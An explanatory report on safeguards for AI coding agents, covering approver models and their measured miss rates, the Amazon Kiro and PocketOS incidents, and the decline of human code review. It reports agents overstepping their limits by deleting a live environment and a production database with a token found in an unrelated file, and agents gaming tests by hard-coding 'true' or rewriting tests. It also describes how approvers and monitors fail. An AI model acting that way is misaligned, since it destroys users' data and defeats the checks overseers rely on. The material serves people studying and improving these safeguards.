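Without the rules, more facts didn't change the average miss rate, but they reduced false blocks from 25% to 16%. With the rules, the same facts removed most of the remaining misses. They helped most when the agent cancelled jobs by number. In those cases, stating the limits without showing earlier results left the miss rate at 60%, and adding the results cut it to 4%. Claude Code's approver doesn't receive those results, which protects it against hostile text but measurably increases misses in this kind of task.

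Some relevant facts, such as what a script will do when it runs, appear in neither the commands nor their results. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an approver called Caper that first runs the command in a sandbox with no network access. It records what changed, uses a model to judge whether those changes fit the user's request, and restores the earlier state if they don't. In a test where the harm came from a tool that the command started, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in 35% to 94% with six existing systems, including auto mode with an OpenAI model as its approver. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. However, it can't undo an email or a change to a remote database, and a record of the command's effects would not have shown that Alex meant only Alex's artifacts.

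Using a stronger model did not reliably reduce misses either. Yang and colleagues sent the recorded requests to a more capable model from each vendor. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but this was because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, declined every one of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. Claude Code's false blocks on a separate set of 224 acceptable actions rose from 23 to 134. In OpenAI's own tests, stronger models did judge both risk and the user's intentions better, so capability presumably helps when the necessary information is available.

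### Stating the limits

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to specify the environment, owner and component it covered. For requests about branches, they instead specified which branches the agent must leave alone. The products' own approvers judged the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, limits stated |
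|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell, so the added sentence helped the approvers distinguish good actions from bad ones. If it had only made them stricter or more lenient, one rate would have fallen and the other risen. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar result. One model's miss rate fell from 13.6% to 1.5%, and its false-block rate from 1.12% to 0.37%, when the written policy included examples.

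Codex's remaining misses come partly from its design, which lets its reviewer approve actions it has rated as poorly authorised. In a second run with the limits stated, the reviewer gave that rating to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 that it also rated as high risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or small. That may be a sensible policy for moving a temporary file, but a colleague whose artifacts have disappeared would probably object.

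Stating the limits helped the agents even more. Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks in each product with the extra sentence, and no agent proposed an out-of-scope action, so the approvers had none to catch. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% in Claude Code, from 34% to 99% in Codex and from 21% to 49% in Qwen Code, whose agent left many tasks unfinished for other reasons. If people said exactly what they meant, this kind of error would rarely arise.

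Two other studies suggest that agents tend to guess when people don't specify exactly what they want or allow. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied the wording of 69 operations tasks to produce 2,208 requests and ran them with approvals switched off. In runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared or live system barely made the agents more hesitant. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, removed the statement of what the user had authorised from otherwise identical tasks, and Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour rose from 0% to 17.1%. They warn that an agent given explicit limits may just match its actions to that text, so a good score on such tasks doesn't show that it can infer unstated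 limits.

The improvement Yang and colleagues measured is probably close to the best case. They took the extra sentences from the benchmark's answers, so the limits were complete and correct, and they didn't test partial or mistaken ones. Real users have to think of the limits in advance, which Yan's participants did badly. But eight different sentences covered all 128 tasks because many tasks shared the same limits, so a team that runs the same kinds of job every week might need to write its rules only once.

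Claude Code's approver reads the project's standing instructions, and users or administrators can describe in plain language which servers, storage and code repositories it should trust or protect. Claude Code can draft part of this description from the project's files and recent commands. The approver also applies limits set in the conversation, so if a user says "don't push", it blocks a push that the default rules would allow. Anthropic warns that such a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

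An approver could also ask the user whenever the limits are unclear. Yang and colleagues suggest this but didn't measure how many questions the approver would ask. Dozens a day would bring back the interruptions it was meant to remove.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Anthropic's 17% and the 54% that Yang and colleagues found for the same product measure different kinds of mistake. Anthropic collected actions that had seemed wrong to someone, while AmPermBench collects ordinary-looking commands that are wrong only because of a limit the user didn't state. Ji and colleagues say their 81% reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. The rates of false blocks also reflect different workloads, since most everyday commands are easy to judge and few of the benchmark's are.

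OpenAI's figures also differ because the company designed Auto-review to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm. OpenAI may therefore intend it to approve the deletion of a minor file outside the user's request, which Yang and colleagues count as a miss because the user hadn't permitted it. They also made Codex ask for approval of changes inside the sandbox, which it normally allows without review, so their 93% measures the reviewer's judgement on cases that it often wouldn't receive in normal use.

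The tested versions also differ. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the approver in March, and Yang and colleagues used Sonnet 5. Yang and colleagues' test also covered the approver run by Claude Code, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now check the actions instead. No published test shows whether the server checks make the same mistakes as the approver run by Claude Code.

The miss rate a developer sees depends on the mix of bad actions the agent attempts. If half resembled Anthropic's cases and half resembled the benchmark's, Claude Code would miss about 36% of them. Codex, with miss rates of 9.7% and 93%, would miss about 51%. Nobody has published the real proportions. Vague requests are common, but many people work alone in their own project, where there are no colleagues' artifacts to delete. The vendors' figures are probably a better guide to that kind of work, and the independent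 figures to work on shared systems.

### What the vendors don't promise

Neither company presents its approver as a guarantee of safety. Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it conceded that someone who carefully approved every action by hand would arguably be worse off using it.

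OpenAI says that Auto-review can make mistakes, especially in unusual or adversarial situations, and that its testers found cases where they could mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues add that it doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for such models.

Auto-review also judges only the actions that need to leave the sandbox, so its protection depends on how the user has set the sandbox's limits. In the billing example, an agent without network access would have to ask before it connected to a remote customer database. The reviewer would then have to work out that the database was live. Claude Code's approver would have to do the same. It blocks changes to production databases by default and looks for signs such as "prod" in a server's name, but Anthropic advises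 users to list their sensitive systems so that it doesn't have to infer which ones they are.

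## Amazon and PocketOS: production failures without a second approval

In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon reportedly deleted the environment behind a live service. In April 2026, another agent deleted the production database that customers depended on at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Neither agent needed a second person's approval first. Amazon disputes much of the reporting on its case. Accounts of the PocketOS deletion mostly agree on what happened but differ over who was at fault.

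### Targets and job cuts

Amazon launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025 and pressed its own staff to use it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* describes the goal as 80% of developers using AI for coding at least once a week, and reports that some employees doubted the tools suited most of their work because of the risk of errors. A target like that can lead people to use agents they don't trust, so high adoption at Amazon isn't by itself evidence that staff trust the tools.

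Amazon also laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January, according to Roytburg (2026), *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more "Sev2" incidents, which need a rapid response to prevent an outage. Amazon denies that the cuts caused the increase in outages. The January cuts came too late to explain what happened in December, and neither side has offered figures that would settle whether the layoffs caused the overall increase.

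### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

The first failure hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), what they are spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times' report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, make some changes. It decided that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up the service ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

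The Financial Times also reported that the agent could do this because AWS treated it as an extension of its operator and gave it the same permissions. Such a change would normally have required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved didn't need it.

Inherited permissions can remove a check even though nobody decided to remove it, turned on a bypass mode or wrote an allow rule. For example, an engineer's account may have access to a live system, perhaps more than the job requires, and the engineer starts an agent that runs under that account. When the agent tries to delete something, the access system allows it because the engineer has permission.

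Unneeded access is more dangerous when an agent has it if the agent is more likely than an engineer to use it. Suppose 100 engineers can each delete a live environment, though none of them needs to, and each would do so by mistake once in 1,000 years of work. The group would average one accident a decade. If agents using those accounts made the same mistake once every 50 years per account, there would be two accidents a year. These rates are invented, but they show why removing access that a company could safely ignore for years may become urgent once agents inherit it.

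By default, Kiro asks its user for authorisation before it acts. Amazon hasn't said whether the engineer saw a request to delete the environment and approved it, or had told Kiro not to ask. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If the engineer did approve the deletion, that was the kind of mistake a second approval is meant to catch.

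### Amazon's first reply

Amazon responded on its news site that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used a role with "broader permissions than expected", and called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon described the event as extremely limited, saying it affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, in mainland China, and no computing, storage, database or AI services. It said no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action, and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

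Most of this is compatible with the newspaper's account. The engineer's access was too broad, and an agent used it to delete a live environment. In its published reply, Amazon neither confirms nor denies the deletion, and it calls the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted. Its argument about manual actions is correct in that a person with that role could also have deleted the environment, but it doesn't show that a person would have been as likely to do so.

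### The retail outages and the sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. The worst, on March 5, lasted about six hours and prevented customers from checking out or seeing prices and account details. Amazon attributed it to a faulty software deployment.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, devoted the weekly retail technology meeting on March 10 to the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" over recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that one bad change broke a lot. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. CNBC reported that Treadwell planned to add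 "controlled friction" to deployments affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site.

Amazon replied that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that its systems had let a human error spread further than it should have, and that AWS was not affected. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company said it did not require senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

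| Disputed point | Press reports | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the December interruption | An agent's choice, with no second approval | User error and a misconfigured role |
| A second AWS incident, involving the Amazon Q Developer tool | Several employees said it happened | At first, that no customer-facing AWS service was affected; later, that the claim was "entirely false" |
| AI's part in the retail incidents | One factor in a trend over several months | One incident, with no AI-written code |
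| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes | Announced in the briefing note | Not a requirement |

The dispute over the retail incidents is partly about which period to count. The briefing note described a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply covers the outages of a single week. Roytburg and others reported that the reference to AI was deleted from the note before the meeting. The deletion alone doesn't show whether Amazon removed an embarrassing finding or corrected a mistaken draft.

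The accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. Amazon may have dropped the rule between the draft and the meeting, or applied something narrower. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a 90-day programme that brought back human and procedural checks, and reports that Amazon disputed the claim that *every* AI-assisted change needed senior sign-off. Amazon could still have required extra approval for changes to critical systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them. It appears to have tightened its checks on retail changes for a time, but the general rule about AI may never have taken effect.

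### What the checks would cost

Amazon does confirm that AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access after the December event, along with staff training. The Stack pointed out that AWS hadn't defined a "peer" or said whether the rule covered access by an agent. It is also unclear what the peer reviews. Approving an engineer's access at the start of a session may take two short approvals a day, but the colleague agrees before anyone knows what the agent will do. If the colleague has to approve each change, they would see a proposal to delete the environment, but they would also have to deal with the prompts and waits that developers have been trying to escape.

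Requiring senior sign-off on all AI-assisted changes would take more time than requiring it only for critical systems. Suppose two senior engineers cover eight junior and mid-level colleagues, each of whom produces five such changes a week, and a review takes 15 minutes. Together, the two would spend ten hours a week on sign-offs, an eighth of their working time, and every change would wait until one of them was free. If one change in ten affects a critical system and only those need approval, they would spend one hour. That is a strong reason to prefer "controlled friction" to a general rule, especially when reviewers already have more code to read.

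A rule requiring senior engineers to review AI-assisted changes might also have missed the one retail incident in which Amazon admits AI played a part. The engineer followed bad advice from AI, but AI didn't write the code, so the change would have gone to a senior engineer only if its author had considered it AI-assisted. A rule based on what the change could break would have applied either way.

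### Checks at Amazon later in 2026

Amazon doesn't seem to have announced that it has ended, extended or automated the peer review rule, but in its public statements since then it has favoured automated limits over repeated human approval.

In June, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that human approval "isn't necessarily the gold standard" because "humans are not terribly consistent" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that his concern is essentially approval fatigue, and that he compares reviewers to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after enough false ones.

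This argument applies to a stream of approvals, but it is weaker against a second approval for a rare and dangerous change, because a colleague who gets two requests a week is less likely to start approving them without thinking. So Brandwine's view is consistent with keeping peer review for production access, and it isn't evidence that AWS dropped that review.

Brandwine also said that every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record that an agent acted on Eric's behalf rather than that Eric acted. Hembree adds that Amazon gives agents tightly limited permissions. If this is true throughout the company, it is a substantial change from December, when agents reportedly had the same access as their operators. A separate identity improves the logs, but it adds protection only when the agent is given less access than the person who started it.

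One of Brandwine's examples closely resembles the December event, although Hembree doesn't connect the two. An agent asked to upgrade a database becomes fixed on deleting and recreating it. Brandwine said that explaining in the agent's instructions why this would cause an outage worked much better than just forbidding it. The explanation may make the mistake rarer, but the agent can still delete the database.

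On December 1, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a product that turns a company's rules for its agents into enforced limits and uses mathematical proof to check that the agents can't break them. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) presents it as a way to keep agents from constantly waiting for people. Unlike testing scenarios one by one, a proof can cover cases that nobody thought to test. But somebody still has to write the right rule, and the rule can only limit actions that pass through the system enforcing it. Amazon sells both agents and the controls on them, so it profits from both if customers accept this substitute for human approval.

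AWS advises customers on its security blog to require human approval of pull requests, so that agents can't put unreviewed code into production. Amazon's public position therefore seems to be that machines should enforce limits on individual actions and people should approve finished code.

The pressure to use AI also eased somewhat. In May, Amazon shut down Kirorank, an unofficial leaderboard that employees had reportedly climbed by running agents on pointless tasks (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). An October memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), called measures such as AI adoption and token usage (the amount of text the models process) "deeply flawed", but also said they correlated well with useful results. Managers are still expected to compare their heaviest and lightest users of AI, so an engineer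 who avoids agents may have to explain why.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes an incident on April 24, 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found login details that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on Railway.

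To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that gives a program access to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also be used to delete volumes, including the one with the production database. The agent sent a single request, and Railway carried it out immediately. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

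Railway confirms the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, Abdelwahab writes that the token was stored on the user's machine and gave access to everything in the account. Crane claims that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but that its set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A token tied to the staging environment would have protected production. But the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, not what it can do there, so a project token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production data.

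Several other checks were missing or failed:

- Railway's API asked for no confirmation and deleted at once, although the same deletion in its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours.
- The volume's ordinary backups were stored in the volume itself, so they appeared to go with it.
- The agent's instructions contained a rule against destructive actions that the user hadn't requested. As Crane quotes it, though, the rule was about commands in git, a version control system, and said nothing about disks.

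Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before running commands. After the deletion, the agent wrote a "confession" saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this as an admission, but a model's later explanation isn't a reliable record of what led to the action. The request itself, which nobody disputes, is better evidence.

### What PocketOS got back

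According to Crane's post, written a little over a day after the deletion, the most recent backup that PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered all of the data. The company keeps separate disaster backups off site, and the deletion had only made the other backups look unavailable in its interface. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says it took two days. Mallett describes a 30-hour outage, but this may reflect when Crane was writing, since PocketOS already had its customers running on the old backup by then. The lasting damage was a weekend of emergency work and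 disruption for the rental firms. Many retellings stop at Crane's first account and make the loss sound permanent.

Railway has since changed its API so that deletions can be undone for 48 hours, and it delays the deletion of backups too.

### What would have stopped each deletion

At Amazon, an attentive second person would probably have stopped the deletion if they had seen the proposed action and not just a request for access. A plainly worded proposal to delete and recreate a live environment is alarming, and a colleague from the same team would probably know that customers were using it.

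The PocketOS request would have been harder to judge. A permission prompt would have shown the word "volumeDelete" and an identification number, but not that the volume was in production. Crane didn't know the token could access that volume, so even a careful reader might have taken it for a staging disk. Deleting a disk is a strange way to fix mismatched login details, so an attentive developer would probably have refused the request or at least questioned it. But most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were more obviously dangerous, so an ordinary prompt would have given PocketOS little protection.

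Narrower permissions would have prevented both failures without anyone having to watch the agent. If Amazon had given Kiro a role that could change the environment but not delete it, the agent would have received an error and had to find another way or ask. A token that could only edit domains would have had the same effect at PocketOS. Like a sandbox, such limits take effort to set up, but they don't delay the actions they allow.

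Backups would have helped PocketOS more than Amazon, because the harm at PocketOS came from missing data. If PocketOS had kept a recent copy outside the volume and known how to restore it, it could have recovered the rental firms' bookings before Saturday morning. None of the reports on Amazon mentions lost data, so a backup would have helped there only if restoring it was faster than rebuilding the environment.

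Railway's 48-hour delay may be the least disruptive of these protections. A volume that someone means to delete is still deleted two days later, and the agent can keep working in the meantime. PocketOS noticed the deletion quickly enough for Crane to contact Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the ability to undo it would have been enough to prevent the weekend's disruption.

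## Code review: software merged without a human reader

Companies that no longer have people approve each of an agent's actions usually still expect someone to read the finished code. AWS advises its customers to keep that check, and engineers at Adobe and Nuro rely on it. But agents can write more code than people have time to read, and a few teams have made reading it optional or forbidden it.

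### From pull request to merge

An author opens a pull request with the changes, and automated tests run on them. A reviewer reads the diff, then comments, asks for revisions or approves. Many teams set up GitHub, which hosts their code, to block the merge until someone other than the author has approved the changes and the tests have passed.

Under strict settings, any edit made after approval cancels it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji and two other engineers build credit-analysis software, mostly through agents. In the last three weeks, when the review rule applied to everyone, edits cancelled approvals on a quarter of pull requests, and reviewers had to approve nearly all of these again. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort".

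### Why the queue grows

An agent's output grows with the computing power a company buys, but people's reading time does not. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) puts time spent on review at 10–15% of working hours in large organisations. The other figures below are assumptions.

- Five developers each work 40 hours a week and spend an eighth of that on review, or 25 hours between them.
- Each review takes 30 minutes, so the team can handle 50 pull requests a week.
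- Before they use agents, the developers open 40 pull requests a week.

The simplest queue model treats the team as one reviewer and lets arrivals and reading times vary at random. If the team can review 50 pull requests a week and receives 40, the average pull request takes 1/(50 − 40) of a week, or half a working day, from opening to the end of its review. If agents raise output by 20%, to 48 a week, the average rises to 1/(50 − 48) of a week, or two and a half working days.

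If output doubles to 80 pull requests a week and the team still reviews 50, the queue grows by 30 every week. After four weeks, 120 are waiting, and a new one waits 2.4 weeks for review. To keep up, the team can increase review time from 25 to 40 hours a week, cut each review from 30 minutes to under 19, or merge 30 pull requests a week unread. Hiring developers helps only if they review more pull requests than their own agents produce.

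At Bashi AI, merges rose from 45 to 129 a week, and the median time between opening a change and merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours. Manji doesn't attribute these increases to agents, because the team changed its review rules and tests in the same weeks. Anthropic reports that its merges per day grew more than tenfold. According to Manji, the company now merges over 30,000 changes a day, and its engineers review the intent of a change instead of every line.

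### How much goes unread

The broadest measurement is *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which uses the histories of 2,860 public GitHub projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the roughly 14% for pull requests written by people.

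So on public projects, people have become less willing to merge agents' work unreviewed. But the reviewer may be the developer who started the agent. The next table shows who took part in reviews in the average project over the whole period, including the early months when most of the agents' work went unreviewed.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
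|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author and the developer who ran it as a second reader, 65.5% of agents' pull requests had at least one second reader, compared with 48% of people's. The figure for agents drops to 25.4% if the agent is just a tool and the developer is checking their own work. Both counts are defensible, because the developer is well placed to notice that the agent misread the request, but won't notice a mistake in the request itself and wants the task finished.

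Other studies give higher figures for unreviewed work, partly because they look for different signs of review. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, or 22%. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found that 79.1% had neither a visible round of feedback nor a correction by a reviewer. Reviewers who read carefully and approve without comment leave none of these signs, so the figures overstate how much goes unread. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) also found that most agent pull requests got no review, and that agents did most of the reviewing that took place.

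Agents' pull requests still merge faster than people's, but the relative gap is shrinking. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for people's rose from about five hours to eight. These times include waiting, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

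It is unclear whether agents' pull requests are larger than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes a study of about 110,000 pull requests in which agents changed more code than people did, and developers later rewrote more of the agents' code. Agarwal and colleagues cite other studies that found agents' changes to be smaller and more focused.

Reviewers may also read less closely as they get used to agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, mostly in the first half of 2025. The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human code in the same projects fell over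 those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and better agent code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments.

Even an approval from a second person's account may not mean that a second person read the code. At Bashi AI, all 263 merges into the main version after October 3, excluding routine updates by a bot, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. Manji had made the decision in some of these cases and left it to the agent in others, but nobody recorded which. A count of approvals would make it look as if a person had reviewed all 263 merges.

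### OpenAI's agent-built product

A team at OpenAI has made human review optional. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, built an internal product in five months without writing any code themselves. Codex agents produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day.

That is about 670 lines per pull request and 2,300 lines per engineer per day. At an assumed reading speed of 400 lines an hour, each engineer would have needed almost six hours a day to read them. This estimate is low because it counts only lines that survived to the end.

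An agent at OpenAI reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and revises until they are all satisfied. It often merges the result itself. The team also replaced reading in other ways:

- The agent starts a separate copy of the product for each change and operates it through a browser, as a user would. When it fixes a bug, it can record one video of the failure and another of the repaired version.
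- The agent checks the copy's logs and performance data, so it can test an instruction such as "start in under 800 milliseconds".
- Automatic rules, also written by Codex, reject code that breaks the product's planned structure.
- Few checks block a merge. The team prefers to correct mistakes afterwards because, as Lopopolo puts it, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

Whether skipping human review is worthwhile depends on how much work a mistake causes. Suppose a reviewer would spend 20 minutes on each of 100 changes, or about 33 hours in total, and would catch four faults. Skipping the review saves time if each fault takes less than about eight hours to fix. That is plausible for an internal beta, where the team can quickly undo a bad change. It is much less plausible for software that bills customers, because undoing the change doesn't correct invoices already sent.

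At first, the engineers also spent every Friday removing what they called "AI slop", which built up because agents copied poor patterns already in the code. Background agents now look for such patterns and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

The product evidently works, since it has hundreds of internal users and some outside testers. But Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults reached those users, and doesn't know whether the code's design will stay coherent over several years. OpenAI also sells Codex, and this team had unusual expertise in making it work. A response on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, also titled *Harness Engineering*, argues that the goal should be to direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily to eliminate it.

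### StrongDM's software factory

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes an AI team at StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to company systems. The team forbids people to write or review code, but people still define the intent, the situations the software must handle and the constraints it must respect. McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025.

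At first, tests did not work as a replacement for reading the code, because agents took shortcuts. An agent could pass a narrow test by making a function always return "true", or it could rewrite the test to match its code. The team therefore wrote *scenarios*, each describing a user's task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. An agent can't rewrite a scenario it can't access, and can't as easily tailor its code to pass it.

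A model then judges the results. StrongDM measures *satisfaction*, the share of observed runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built imitations of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. The imitations also let the team test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

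An average satisfaction score can hide the most serious failures. If 990 of 1,000 runs satisfy the user, the score is 99%, whether the other ten show a badly placed button or give a stranger access to a customer's database. An imitation of Slack can also lack the one behaviour of the real service that would break the product. McCarthy reports neither a fault rate nor a comparison with human review. Willison, who saw a demonstration, associates the approach with the "Dark Factory", a term for software development in which nobody looks at the code.

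### What model reviewers catch

OpenAI trained a model to review code and chose to let it miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers will stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy. They want it to make comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

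Here C_saved is the time a correct comment saves, C_verification is the time a person takes to check the comment, and C_false alarm is the further time lost if the comment is wrong. If these are 60, 10 and 20 minutes, a comment is worth making only if it is more than 37.5% likely to be correct, so the reviewer should not report a bug it rates as 30% likely. If catching the bug would save 50 hours, the threshold falls to about 1%.

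This preference for fewer comments makes sense when people also read the code. If nobody does, a false alarm mostly wastes another agent's time, so the automated reviewer should report many more suspected problems. OpenAI already does something similar in training, accepting false alarms from its automated checks to catch more mistakes. A team that drops human review but keeps a reviewer tuned to how many false alarms people will tolerate has probably set the threshold for reporting too high.

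The reviewer finds real problems. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, although a change doesn't prove that the comment had identified a fault. For pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud, the figure was 46%. In a test on known faults, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the faults in Codex's code than in human code. Shared blind spots may be part of the reason, because the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the code. The test included only faults that people had already identified, so it can't measure how many the model and people both miss. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

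Evidence from public projects is less favourable to model reviewers in general. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that developers merged 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The lower merge rate may partly reflect which pull requests people chose to review. The paper also examined 98 closed pull requests that only AI had reviewed, and in most of them less than a third of the feedback was useful. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, 2026) found that pull requests with more bot comments took longer to resolve and had lower-quality feedback on average.

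*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of human and AI-involved review, covering 1.02 million pull requests in 207 public projects. The measures were the time to a decision per thousand lines and the frequency of six "review smells", or warning signs in the review process. These include changes of more than 500 lines, decisions that take over two days, and one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests.

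Reviews became faster in two of the three groups of projects after AI agents joined them. In the group that adopted agents most abruptly, review time fell by 4.5 days per thousand lines from a starting point of 10.4. However, 78% to 94% of pull requests with AI reviewers had at least one smell, compared with 69% to 76% of those that only people reviewed.

The comparison doesn't show that AI review leads to worse code, because Zhong and colleagues didn't measure faults in the merged code. Most of the increase came from repeated use of the same reviewer, which rose from 16% of human-only reviews to 53% of those with AI agents. A single reviewer may well have a narrow view, but a project that assigns one AI reviewer to every pull request triggers this warning almost by definition, even if that reviewer catches every bug.

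Model reviewers are also starting to approve pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have been able to allow this since September 1, though it is off by default. Manji notes that these reviews can count towards the approvals a project requires, whereas Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any.

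### The case for ending human review

Monperrus argues that mandatory human review should end for most changes. Code review is meant to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of how its software is changing. Monperrus claims that agents can now do all of this faster and more cheaply than people can. An agent can read the whole project and its history, run the tests and fix the defects it finds, at any hour.

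Monperrus also argues that having agents write code and people review all of it is a dead end. The code looks convincing, the tests pass, and careful reading takes too much effort, so people approve changes without really checking them, while the review queue delays everything. As agents catch more faults, human reviewers have fewer left to find but cost as much as before, so at some point their review is no longer worth the cost. Huang and colleagues use the same logic in their model of a worker who stops checking.

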